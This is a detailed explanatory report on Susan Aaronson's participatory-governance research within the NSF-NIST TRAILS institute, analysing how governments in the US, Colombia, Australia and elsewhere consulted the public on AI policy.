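# Susan Aaronson's work in the NSF-NIST Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)

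## What is TRAILS, and what does Susan Aaronson do in it?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is a joint research institute of the University of Maryland, George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its researchers study what makes people trust artificial intelligence (AI), how to build systems that deserve that trust, and which public policies sustain it. Two US government agencies pay for the work: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.

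Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at GW, is a co-principal investigator of TRAILS, so she shares responsibility for the funded project with its lead investigator. She leads its research on participatory governance, which means making rules and policy with the people they affect as well as with officials and experts. Much of that research comes from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (the Hub), a smaller group at GW that she founded before TRAILS and still directs.

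### Funding and structure

NSF announced TRAILS on 4 May 2023 as one of seven new AI institutes, which received $140 million in total. TRAILS received $20 million. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, an entry in a database of US government awards, lists the award number as 2229885 and the term as 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, directs the institute and is its lead principal investigator. David Broniatowski, a professor of engineering management and systems engineering, heads the GW side and is deputy director.

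NIST contributes staff time as well as money. Under the launch plan, its officials work with TRAILS on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods for qualities such as safety, fairness, privacy and reliability. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, explained the agency's interest by saying in a NIST statement that the ability to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and how it affects people, "is limited".

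The universities argued for the institute on the grounds that developers build AI systems out of public view, so the people the systems affect most have little say in them, and some of those people suffer harm that nobody designed the systems to prevent. In the launch announcement, TRAILS's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023), Broniatowski gave the example of training data that carry the values and biases of the designers, or of the workers who label the data, while users assume the output is objective. The official summary of the award also gives an economic reason, which is that people will adopt AI more slowly if they do not find it trustworthy. The proposed remedy for both the harm and the slow adoption is wider participation.

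### What the institute means by trustworthy AI

TRAILS describes trustworthy AI systems as those that "users, developers, and deployers see as accountable, responsible, and unbiased". This definition makes trustworthiness partly a matter of opinion, and people could think well of a badly flawed system. Daumé addressed this problem at the launch, warning in the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law* (2023) that people "overtrust" AI to do things it cannot do, and so hand power to systems that do not serve them, but also "undertrust" AI that could help them. The institute therefore aims to match people's trust to what a system merits, which sometimes means reducing trust. Checking the match requires a measure of merit that does not depend on opinion.

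Researchers close to the institute have since conceded that the term has no settled meaning. In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) drew on a discussion among the leaders of interdisciplinary institutes at GW and found four outlooks behind the phrase. A technocratic outlook treats trust as something to measure, a relational one treats it as a social contract between people who can act for themselves, a critical one sets trust against power, and a pragmatic one focuses on everyday checking. They conclude that a rigorous framework has to make room for all four, including their contradictions. Aaronson lists the article among her publications. NIST's work on benchmarks fits best with the technocratic outlook and her work on public participation with the relational one, so the disagreement also exists within the institute.

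### The four research strands

TRAILS divides its research into four strands, each under one lead:

- **Participatory design.** Katie Shilton, who studies ethics and technology at Maryland's College of Information, leads work that brings the people affected by an AI system into its development and use.
- **Methods and metrics.** Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, leads the development of machine-learning algorithms and measures that reflect those people's values and help them understand how a system behaves.
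- **Sense-making.** Broniatowski leads research on how people interpret AI systems, and on how far a system's reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability produce an appropriate level of trust.
- **Participatory governance.** Aaronson leads research on what governments can do to foster trust in AI and to widen participation in it.

Virginia Byrne of Morgan State works across all four strands on community projects in AI and education, and Valerie Reyna of Cornell contributes research on human judgement.

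Patients who help a hospital choose how a diagnostic tool presents its results are taking part in participatory design, while patients who comment to a government on a draft law about such tools are taking part in participatory governance. In TRAILS's *Research*, Aaronson's strand has two questions: how policymakers at every level, in the United States and abroad, can foster trust in AI systems, and how they can give developers and deployers a reason to accept broader participation and more accountability. The award summary describes the governance strand more broadly, as documenting and analyzing how governments regulate data and technologies. That description covers her papers on data policy as well as her studies of public consultation, in which governments formally invite comment on a policy question or a draft.

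At the launch, Aaronson summed up the premise of her strand by saying that "there is no trust without participation and no accountability without participation". Taken literally, this is too strong, since airline passengers trust aircraft without having had any hand in aviation rules. She had been more cautious two months earlier, in a paper on government AI programmes summarised in TRAILS's *Susan Ariel Aaronson, Co-PI*, where she wrote that "no one knows how to build trust in AI". The launch statement works better as a hypothesis that trust should grow if governments invite the public in and respond to what they hear. A full test would require measuring trust before and after such an exercise. Her studies mostly examine the earlier question of whether governments do invite the public in and respond.

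### Aaronson's background and the Hub

Aaronson came to AI from international trade. Her earlier articles deal with the flow of data across borders and with digital protectionism, which is the use of rules on data and online services to shield domestic firms. She teaches the history of the World Trade Organization and the wider postwar economic system. Data connects trade to AI, because AI systems learn from large collections of data and trade agreements help decide when data may cross a border.

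Aaronson set up the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub in 2019 at GW's Elliott School of International Affairs with money from American foundations. Her George Washington University staff profile, *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, names Ford and Minderoo among the funders of the Hub's research. The Hub's home page lists two people, Aaronson as founder and director and Michael D. Moreno as research associate for AI and data governance. Moreno is also her co-author on several recent papers. Besides research, the Hub runs free public events and briefs policymakers and journalists on request.

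Its mapping project compares how countries handle data governance, the laws, rules and practices that decide how data may be collected, shared and used. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Global Data Governance Mapping* (2021) began with 52 cases, 51 countries and the European Union. A year later the Hub had extended the map to 68 countries and the Union. For each one the researchers looked for evidence of government activity under six headings:

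- strategies;
- laws and regulations;
- structural changes, such as new public bodies;
- human rights and ethical guidelines;
- public participation;
- mechanisms for international cooperation.

George Washington University published the results in *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022). The United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, New Zealand and France had the most comprehensive approach, while Egypt, Algeria, Botswana, Cuba and Tanzania had barely started. The United States stood out for leading the digital economy but lagging in data governance. Poorer countries tended to focus on regulation and new structures and did little on human rights or ethics. The five leading countries still satisfied the most indicators in the project's third year, according to a newsletter from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub.

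A count like this can show that a country has a data strategy or an advisory committee, but not whether either does any good. The researchers went somewhat further on public participation, and their findings point towards Aaronson's later work. Most countries asked for comments on their data strategies and draft laws, but many did little to change policy in response. Most had also created advisory committees, generally filled with academics and business experts. The Hub is now revising the map to reflect how different types of AI system have affected data governance. Other scholars can find the earlier data through the QoG Data Finder, a catalogue at the University of Gothenburg.

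### Why a trade and data group belongs in TRAILS

Daumé, Goldstein and Broniatowski are computer scientists or engineers, and Aaronson is the only strand lead who works in international affairs. Her colleagues can design a method that explains why a model rejected a loan application. Law and administration determine whether a regulator will require lenders to use the method and whether borrowers get a say in that requirement. The Hub had spent four years comparing how governments decide such questions for data.

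It also brought contacts. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub lists among its collaborators the World Trade Organization, the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, the US International Trade Commission, the Senate AI Caucus, technology trade associations and the consumer group Public Citizen. TRAILS and the Hub held a joint conference on gaps in the governance of the data behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots.

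In early 2024, Aaronson and Broniatowski won a grant in the first round of TRAILS seed funding, which gives the institute's own researchers small sums to start new projects. According to George Washington University's *Elliott Faculty Awarded TRAILS AI Institute Seed Funding* (2024), they planned to go through publications by TRAILS researchers, pick out those with policy implications, and summarise each by research question, issue and likely use in policymaking. They would use the summaries to build a prototype of a searchable website for policymakers, which they could then test for usefulness over time.

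### Which of her work counts as TRAILS work

Aaronson holds several posts at once, so her name on a paper does not show who funded it. The best evidence is an acknowledgement in the paper itself. In the first footnote of *Lost in Translation*, which compares AI consultations in three countries, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) state that TRAILS supported the work "in part" under award 2229885. A record in NSF's public access repository, the agency's online archive of publications from research it has funded, is also evidence. The repository lists Aaronson's *Data Disquiet* (2024), on the data used to train chatbots, under the same award number.

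A work's publisher, its inclusion in Aaronson's TRAILS profile, and her byline are all poor evidence that TRAILS funded it. Both of these papers were written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where Aaronson is a senior fellow, but CIGI also published papers of hers from before TRAILS began. Her TRAILS profile includes work from 2022, the year before the award started. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Susan Aaronson*, gives her TRAILS title and a disclaimer that her opinions are not NSF's, but no funding credit for any article.

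By this test, the first two editions of the data governance map are Hub work because they predate the award, while *Lost in Translation* and *Data Disquiet* are TRAILS work. The test is imprecise because "in part" doesn't specify the size of the contribution, and a paper may lack a repository record only because nobody deposited it.

### The institute in late 2026

Aaronson still held her role in late 2026, when TRAILS listed her as the lead for participatory governance and GW listed her as co-principal investigator. She now also directs GW's Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, a separate body with its own research on AI, energy and space policy.

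The award has kept its original size and end date. By September 2025 the government had committed $17,190,049 of the $20 million, up from an initial $2.25 million, and HigherGov listed the agreement as ongoing. TRAILS has changed some of its language but kept its commitment to participation. In 2023 it promised technology that would serve diverse groups "rather than being controlled by a few experts or solely driven by profit". It now describes the same strand of work in terms of opportunities "for all Americans to actively shape and benefit from AI".

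TRAILS's seed funding has shrunk. Eight projects shared just over $1.5 million in the first round. In the fourth, which Ventsias (2026) reported for the University of Maryland on 5 August, five projects shared just over $515,000, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. TRAILS expects the recipients to use early results to compete for larger outside grants, which is sensible because the institute's own award ends in May 2028.

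Policy projects remain a steady minority in these rounds. In the third round, TRAILS funded Zoe Szajnfarber of GW to study how more mature fields divide responsibility for safety among levels and actors, and to apply the lessons to AI (TRAILS, 2025). The August 2026 round includes a project on local government by Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher at GW, with Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland. They will use case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how local officials define trustworthy AI, whether officials involve the public in decisions about using it, and how they handle accountability problems. The researchers plan to turn the results into practical guidance for cities and counties across the country.

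## How does the Hub judge whether a government listened?

Aaronson's studies of public consultation rest on an argument she made in *Missing Persons* (2023) with Adam Zable, then the Hub's director of emerging technologies. They begin by observing that people rely on AI systems they cannot inspect. People who later find that someone has misused their data may stop trusting both the system and the officials who regulate it.

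Officials who write AI policy usually start by asking experts, many of them from businesses and professional associations with a stake in the result. Aaronson (2025) writes in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that ordinary people may see AI differently from those who invest in, build or deploy it, so consulting the public can help officials understand its risks. Aaronson and Zable add that people who have discussed a regulation may understand it better and comply more readily.

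Aaronson describes a feedback loop in which officials ask for comments, the public answers, and officials show what they did with the answers. She compares it to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose a hypothesis and their peers test it. She argues that people who can see that officials took their comments seriously have a reason to trust the policy and, through it, the technology.

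This mixes a claim about better policy with a claim about trust. A consultation may improve a policy even if hardly anyone hears of it, but it can raise public trust only if people know it happened.

### Why officials hear from so few people

Aaronson and Zable concede that consulting the public on AI is difficult. The subject is complex, and most people have little time and would need to know more about the risks and benefits before they could comment usefully on a national strategy. The economist Mancur Olson argued that most citizens are "rationally ignorant" about public affairs, because each expects to have almost no influence and so gains little by studying the issues.

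Olson's work also explains who does take part. A person who ignores politics in general may still join a union, a patients' charity or a trade association that speaks for them on one issue. Aaronson and Zable call such groups the organised public and everyone else the unorganised public. Organised groups hire lobbyists, testify to legislatures and sit on advisory bodies, whereas the unorganised public speaks to policymakers only when asked. Officials therefore face few immediate consequences if they never ask, and some who do ask lack the will to turn the answers into policy. People who distrust a government are also less inclined to answer its questions.

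### The five questions

To compare governments, Aaronson and Zable asked five questions about each consultation and broke them down into 14 indicators, most of which a researcher can check against published documents:

- **How and when did the government engage with citizens?** Six indicators cover matters such as whether anyone outside government had a say at the initial stage, and whether there was more than one round.
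- **What materials did it provide?** The researchers looked for background documents that would help people to give informed advice.
- **Did it try to reach a broad public?** They checked for offline as well as online ways to take part, and for efforts to include people with disabilities or historically marginalised groups.
- **Who took part?** This depends on whether the government published the comments, the names of the commenters or a summary of their backgrounds.
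- **Did it show that it used the feedback?** The researchers separated governments that merely acknowledged comments from those that explained how they incorporated them.

To study a single consultation more closely, the Hub uses what it calls a landscape analysis. The researcher lists everyone who answered, sorts them by type (such as companies, universities, civil society groups and individuals) and compares their comments with what the government then did. Aaronson used this method in *Talking to a Brick Wall* to study a US consultation on open AI models.

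The sorting shows how far a consultation reached beyond organised groups. Of the 51 comments on Norway's AI strategy, for example, Aaronson and Zable attributed about 26 per cent to professional associations and less than 4 per cent to unaffiliated individuals. The categories are rough, however. A member of Human Rights Watch may also be an expert on big data, as Aaronson and Zable point out, and an anonymous commenter may fit none of them.

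### The IAP2 spectrum

The Hub then places each government on a scale devised by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run public consultations. The scale has five levels, each with a promise that officials make to the public (IAP2, 2018). Aaronson and Zable turned the levels into questions they could answer for each country, and split the second level into three.

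| IAP2 level | Promise to the public | Test in *Missing Persons* |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | Did the government help people understand the issue before it published the strategy? |
| Consult | To keep people informed, listen to them, acknowledge their concerns and report how their input influenced the decision | Did it ask both the organised and the unorganised public for comment? Did it acknowledge the comments? Did it report how they influenced the strategy? |
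| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and report how their input influenced the decision | Did it work directly with the public throughout? |
| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and adopt it as far as possible | Did it develop the initial direction with the public and show that it took their concerns into the decisions? |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Did it leave the final decision to the public? |

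Splitting the second level makes the comparison more informative, because many governments ask for comments but far fewer explain what they did with them. It also sets a lower standard for "consult" than IAP2's original promise, under which a government must report on the comments' influence as well as collect them.

IAP2 says that different levels of the scale are legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern involved, so a higher level is not always better. An elected government has good reasons not to let whoever answers a web survey decide the final text of a national strategy, so not reaching "empower" is hardly a fault. A government that invites comments and then ignores them is easier to criticise, because it has broken the promise attached to the level it chose.

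The scale is under revision. IAP2 (2026) invited comments on proposed changes until 17 June. A working group sent its recommendations to the association in late July, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant who took part. Under the proposal, informing people would support every level but no longer be a level itself, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. The association had not yet approved the changes when the consultant wrote the post. The changes would make little difference to the Hub's main findings, which depend on whether governments acknowledged and used comments.

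### What *Missing Persons* found

Aaronson and Zable applied the five questions to national AI strategies, in which governments set out what they want from AI and what they will fund. They started from the 68 countries and the European Union in the Hub's data governance map. They counted a strategy only if it was a single authoritative document, so they excluded Colombia, which had spread its plans over several.

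As of October 2022, 43 of the 69 governments had an AI strategy. Twenty-five of the 43 had not consulted the public about it, and the study examined the other 18. Thirteen of these had issued an open invitation to comment. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay gave evidence, in the researchers' judgment, that comments had shaped the final text.

On the IAP2 scale, seven of the 18 did not reach even "inform". India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had released a finished strategy, and Norway gave no information with its request. For Malaysia and Türkiye, the researchers could not verify that officials had given people information beforehand. France, Ireland, Malaysia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom published comments or summaries of them but did not show that they had changed anything in response.

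Only Chile reached "involve", and no government reached "collaborate". Chile's government began with a small group of experts, released an outline for comment, and then held webinars, regional round tables and a formal consultation. Officials then published a report on how they had used the suggestions. They had reworded some objectives and added others, including one to promote the regulation of personal data.

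Few people took part in most countries. The researchers counted 46 responses in the United States and 51 in Norway, although France received 2,407 contributions. Governments allowed about a month for comments on average, and some allowed only two weeks. Aaronson and Zable could not tell whether the low numbers were due to a lack of interest or of publicity. They concluded that AI governance may be aimed at the people but "is not by the people", and that governments were missing an opportunity to build trust.

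The paper's counts are somewhat inconsistent. It describes the four responsive governments as a subset of the 13 that invited everyone to comment, but Germany, one of the four, consulted only organisations and is not on the list of 13. The German government also didn't explicitly say how it used the comments; the researchers inferred an influence from the space its strategy devoted to them. By a strict count, three of the 13 open consultations led to a documented response. The list of 13 formal consultations also includes Jordan and Peru, which asked for comments after publication, although the paper defines such requests as informal. Correcting these points would make the governments look slightly less responsive, which wouldn't change the main conclusion.

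The figures cover 2022 and 2023, and several governments have revised their strategies since. Aaronson and Zable acknowledge that their sample is not representative of the world's countries. *Missing Persons* gives Aaronson's TRAILS title in her biography but credits no TRAILS award, and the count dates from eight months before the award began. The paper is therefore best treated as Hub work that supplied a method for her later TRAILS studies.

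### Does participation raise trust?

*Missing Persons* doesn't measure trust, so the evidence that participation raises trust has to come from other sources, and most of that evidence isn't about AI.

Experiments give some support to Aaronson's feedback loop. In *Does the Meeting Style Matter?* (2021), Collins randomly assigned people to watch one of three clips of real school board meetings: one with no public participation, one with public comments, and one with comments followed by a reasoned response from the board. People who saw the more participatory and deliberative meetings trusted local officials more. The third clip comes close to Aaronson's loop, since viewers could see officials answering.

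Amirkhanyan, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Examining attitudes toward public participation across sectors*, gave 1,000 US residents a description of a hypothetical local food assistance programme. They varied at random whether ordinary people had helped design and run it, what kind of organisation delivered it, and how an outside body rated its performance. Respondents had more confidence in the programme when the public had taken part. They also rated it as more efficient, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The performance ratings also affected respondents' judgements, which suggests that consultation would not protect an AI system with a poor record from losing public confidence.

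Because both experiments assigned people at random, they are good evidence that hearing about participation can improve opinions. They are weaker evidence about national AI policy. The researchers told everyone in the relevant groups about the public's role, while most citizens of a country that received 46 or 51 comments on its AI strategy will never know that the government asked for them. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a familiar local service. Amirkhanyan and colleagues measured confidence in a programme, which is narrower than trust in a government or a technology.

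Evidence from actual online participation is less encouraging. *The E-Participation Paradox*, which links countries' provision for online participation with their citizens' trust in government, reports that trust has not risen with participation and that participation has sometimes undermined it. The outcome depends on whether a country suffers from what the study calls democratic fatigue. Unlike a randomised experiment, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of participation, but it covers what governments offer in practice, including exercises that produce no result. By Aaronson's argument, those exercises would disappoint people because the officials never complete the loop.

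Trust in government may also lead people to participate. *Exploring the Relationship between Trust in Government and Citizen Participation* draws on the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes, and finds that people who trust government institutions are more likely to vote and sign petitions, though they attend demonstrations less often. If a country has both lively consultations and high trust, the trust might therefore be the cause.

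The closest evidence on AI comes from *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a paper in NSF's public access repository by María Isabel Magaña Arango and Katie Shilton, who leads TRAILS's participatory design strand. According to the paper, a research institute, presumably TRAILS, funds one of them. They reviewed 95 projects around the world that brought outsiders into the design, evaluation or governance of AI. They looked for "shared tasks", meaning parts of AI development that experts and other participants carry out together. In one project, volunteers at a food charity helped decide how an algorithm should weigh fairness against efficiency when it matched donations to recipients.

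The review separates people's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. Someone who helps choose training data learns what the system can and cannot do, and may trust it more as a result. The developers learn which data are unsuitable and can build a better system. Magaña Arango and Shilton regard the better system as the more important benefit, because participants' increased trust may reach the wider public only indirectly. They reason from project descriptions and did not measure anyone's trust. They call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven".

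Consultation is therefore easier to justify as a way to improve policy than as a way to make a whole population trust AI. Even a small consultation could warn officials of a problem that no expert had raised.

### What public documents cannot show

The Hub relies mainly on what governments publish, although Aaronson and Zable also contacted the agencies and individuals responsible for the strategies. Published records are easy to collect across many countries, and other researchers can check them, but they can disappear. In Uruguay, an official replied to each of the 28 comments on the consultation website, but the government took the site down before Aaronson and Zable could analyse the comments. Magaña Arango and Shilton found that Colombia's AI policy website went offline after a change of administration.

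Even a complete archive would not always show whether public comments changed a policy. If an official reads a comment and drops a paragraph from a draft without telling anyone, the Hub will record no response, although the comment changed the policy. A government can also credit the public with an idea that its own staff had already adopted. Consultation records also leave out what lobbyists said in private meetings. Interviews with officials and a comparison of successive drafts would help with some of these problems, but would cost much more per country.

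The Hub is right to leave out unrecorded influence if only visible responses build trust. But leaving it out matters if the question is whether officials listened, because the method can only detect listening that left evidence.

A more fundamental problem is that agencies decide what goes into the record. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents on three American public-sector technologies and described a "legibility trap". In this trap, agencies record input that fits their categories, such as attendance figures and concerns about data security, and leave out the demands that would constrain them most, above all the demand not to use the system.

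One of their cases is a tool Allegheny County uses to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. According to an evaluation, the outsiders consulted included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but none of the documents lists affected families as participants. In Detroit, residents told the city council that police were using racially biased facial recognition against Black people. A councillor answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

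Oakland did better because a local law requires the council to consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. Even there, a lawsuit later accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases do not show how common it is. All three are American and involve organised opposition. Judging what an official document has omitted also takes some interpretation. The risk nevertheless applies to AI strategies, which generally aim to promote the technology and may have no heading for comments that oppose promoting it. A landscape analysis offers some protection, because the researcher can read the original comments as well as the official account of them. This is possible for countries such as Norway and the United States,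 which published the comments on their strategies, but not for Australia, which reported 90 submissions and gave no information about who sent them.

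## What did the studies of AI consultations find?

After *Missing Persons*, the Hub turned from national strategies to individual consultations. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson studied how the US government consulted the public on open AI models. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno compared that consultation with one in Colombia and one in Australia. *Lost in Translation* is TRAILS work, and *Talking to a Brick Wall* probably is too, since NSF's public access repository holds a copy.

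Aaronson and Moreno concluded that the Colombian, American and Australian governments all invited comments and then did little with them. The evidence supports this best for Colombia. American and Australian officials used the comments more than this conclusion implies.

### The American consultation on open models

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a public consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, which developers set by training it on large amounts of data. At the time, Meta let the public download the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models secret and let people use those models only through its own services.

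People who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers and adapt it without sharing their data with the developer. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they have spread. Researchers stripped the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, ran the consultation. In its request for comment, NTIA (2024) said it would use the responses in a report to the president. It asked nine main questions with sub-questions, 52 in all, and gave people about a month to reply online, by post or by phone.

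After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments. Individuals sent 241 (74 per cent), 81 of them anonymously. Firms sent 9 per cent, research organisations 8 per cent, non-profits 5 per cent and trade associations 3 per cent. Most people answered only one or two questions, some seemed confused by them, and a few sent tweets or artwork. The cloud company Databricks was one of the few to answer every question. Most commenters supported open models, though many also described risks.

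NTIA did little to publicise the consultation. Alan Davidson, then its head, announced it in December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology and promoted it again at the Center for Strategic and International Studies six days before it closed. Both are Washington policy organisations whose audiences were likely to follow such matters anyway. Aaronson found no sign of round tables or of outreach through other groups, although she notes that NTIA was not required to disclose every meeting.

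Her main criticism is that the final report, which NTIA published in July 2024, "barely referred to the comments" and gave no details of the public response. When she asked NTIA to explain, staff agreed to speak to her on 4 October 2024 and then cancelled, an experience she compares to talking to a brick wall.

### How often did NTIA cite the comments?

NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), shows that this criticism goes too far. The agency states that it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and other outreach, including two public events. Of the first 125 endnotes, 21 cite public comments, from 39 different commenters, and many of these notes quote the comments at length. The main text also mentions commenters' arguments several times, such as the claim that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

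Some comments appear to have shaped the analysis. NTIA built its report around "marginal risk", the risk that open weights add to that from closed models and existing technologies such as search engines. The report quotes 17 commenters in support. Davidson had already said in his March 2024 speech that the agency had learned the importance of marginal risk, and Aaronson quotes the speech as the only evidence she found that the agency was listening. NTIA might have chosen the same approach without any comments, but its officials had at least read them and recognised a widely shared view.

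NTIA also reported that commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said that no general estimate was possible. NTIA quoted all three and recommended that the government track the gap itself.

A narrower version of Aaronson's criticism still holds. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments but received almost none of the attention. Of the 39 commenters who did receive attention, 36 were organisations or working groups, mostly companies, trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups. The others were two named individuals and a group of researchers. None was anonymous.

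There may be an innocent explanation, since a short message in favour of open source gives officials little to quote on a technical question. But NTIA could have summarised what individuals said in a page or two. The main text also doesn't report how many commenters favoured restrictions, or identify any recommendation that changed because of a comment. In the terms of *Missing Persons*, NTIA listened to the organised public but gave the unorganised public little sign that it had been heard.

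### Colombia and Australia

Aaronson and Moreno chose their three countries partly because all three had published the comments they received, which let the researchers sort the respondents. As a result, the sample leaves out less transparent governments. Aaronson and Moreno name Canada as a country that withholds comments for privacy reasons. The Hub has examined Canada separately in *Are Public Concerns about AI Falling on Deaf Ears in Canada?*

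| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with downloadable weights | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Time to comment | About a month in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | About two months in 2023 |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 published |
| Responses per million people | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academia (57.5%) | Individuals (36%) |
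| Live events | Two public events | None found | 11 round tables and a town hall |

The rates assume populations of about 340 million, 52 million and 27 million.

Colombia's science ministry, MinCiencias, gave people the least chance to comment. It released its draft on 27 January 2024, two days before the consultation opened, but did not attach it to the call for comments, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the consultation on X only five days before the deadline. It published the final roadmap on 12 February, six days after the consultation closed, which was enough time to read the 73 responses but left little time to rethink a national plan. The ministry had already consulted academics and business leaders, who helped to shape the draft before the wider public could comment.

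Australia's industry department did much more. It published a discussion paper and background material, then held three round tables with ministers, eight other round tables and an online town hall. These events drew 549 participants, although some people may have attended more than one or also sent a written submission. The town hall alone had 345, more than the number of comments NTIA received. The department did not publish details of who took part, so the researchers could not tell whether the events reached a broader public.

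The comparison cannot show how much of Australia's extra response came from better publicity, because the consultations also differed in timing and subject. Australia's coincided with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government had unlawfully used an automated system to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment. More people could also answer Australia's questions about AI regulation in general than NTIA's questions about model weights.

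The published Australian submissions included 161 from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities and other research bodies, 65 from non-profits and 30 from trade associations. These figures come from the researchers' table, whose entries add up to 447, but some figures in their text differ. For example, the text gives the trade associations' share as 14.3 per cent instead of 6.7. It also gives the number of anonymous individuals in Australia as 81, the same as in the United States, while the table gives 47.

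### Were the respondents unrepresentative?

Aaronson and Moreno emphasise that far less than 1 per cent of each population responded. A low rate does not prove that the respondents held unusual views. Opinion pollsters often question about a thousand people in a large country, but they select or weight the sample so that it resembles the population, whereas in a consultation people decide for themselves whether to respond. If ten times as many open-source enthusiasts had written to NTIA, the response rate would have risen, but the comments would have been no more representative.

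A poll that Aaronson cites is better evidence of a skew. In 2023 YouGov asked 1,128 Americans whether developers should open-source powerful AI models. Twenty-three per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no and 30 per cent did not know. Most of the people who wrote to NTIA were in favour. The questions differed somewhat, because YouGov specified "powerful" models and mentioned biological weapons among the opponents' arguments. Even so, the difference in responses is large enough to suggest that NTIA heard disproportionately from supporters.

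The skew matters less if officials use a consultation to find arguments than if they use it to measure public opinion.

Aaronson and Moreno go further and describe the American respondents as "insiders". That is hard to reconcile with the 74 per cent who wrote as individuals. The word fits the companies and think tanks better. The anonymous commenters included people who described themselves as an artist, a systems engineer and a high-school teacher. Such people may care a great deal about AI but have no influence in Washington. A third of the individuals gave no name, so the researchers could not establish how many worked for AI firms and how many were ordinary users.

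The shares of individuals among respondents in the three countries are not comparable. In Colombia, the researchers sorted almost all of the 73 respondents by the sector they worked in and classed only one as an individual. A professor who answered in a private capacity could therefore count under academia in Colombia and as an individual in the United States. Still, the high share of academics in Colombia suggests that the ministry reached few people outside professional circles.

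### Was none of the three governments responsive?

Using the Hub's version of the IAP2 spectrum, Aaronson and Moreno judge that all three governments informed the public, asked for comments and acknowledged them. They judge none of the governments responsive, because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies". This test is stricter than the one in *Missing Persons*, which required a government to report how the comments had influenced its strategy.

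Australia appears to pass the earlier test. In an interim response in January 2024, its government summarised the comments it had received and matched concerns to measures. Some submissions had called for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails and promised to consider a permanent body. It also responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno report all this themselves, and acknowledge that officials explained how the comments had influenced the group's creation.

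There is a case for their stricter verdict, since the expert group was a modest step that lasted only until 30 September 2024, and a government might have set one up without being asked. An interim response also contains more promises than action. But Australia completed Aaronson's feedback loop, and a scale that gives it the same mark as Colombia hides the most useful difference in the study.

In Colombia, officials wrote in the final roadmap that the comments had improved it. When Moreno asked for details, the ministry replied in May 2025 that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but it gave no examples. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. On the present evidence, it is fair to conclude that the ministry was unresponsive. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions could show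 whether the ministry had changed anything, but not why.

The United States falls between the two. NTIA used comments from organisations as evidence and cited them by name, but did not explain how the comments had affected its recommendations.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Aaronson and Moreno recommend improving AI literacy, with videos and plain-language guides to help people comment. They cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which 73 per cent understood what AI is but respondents knew less about particular applications. The survey shows a need for information, but not that providing it would lead more people to take part. NTIA could have made its consultation easier at almost no cost by asking the general public three or four questions and leaving the other 48 or so to specialists.

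They also want wider publicity, including appeals by celebrities and other trusted figures, and regular online town halls. Australia's participation numbers are encouraging, with the reservations above. But more participants would not solve the problem of self-selection. In 2020 Statistics Canada gathered answers from 37,000 people in two weeks through an open online survey about COVID-19, but warned that the respondents did not represent the population.

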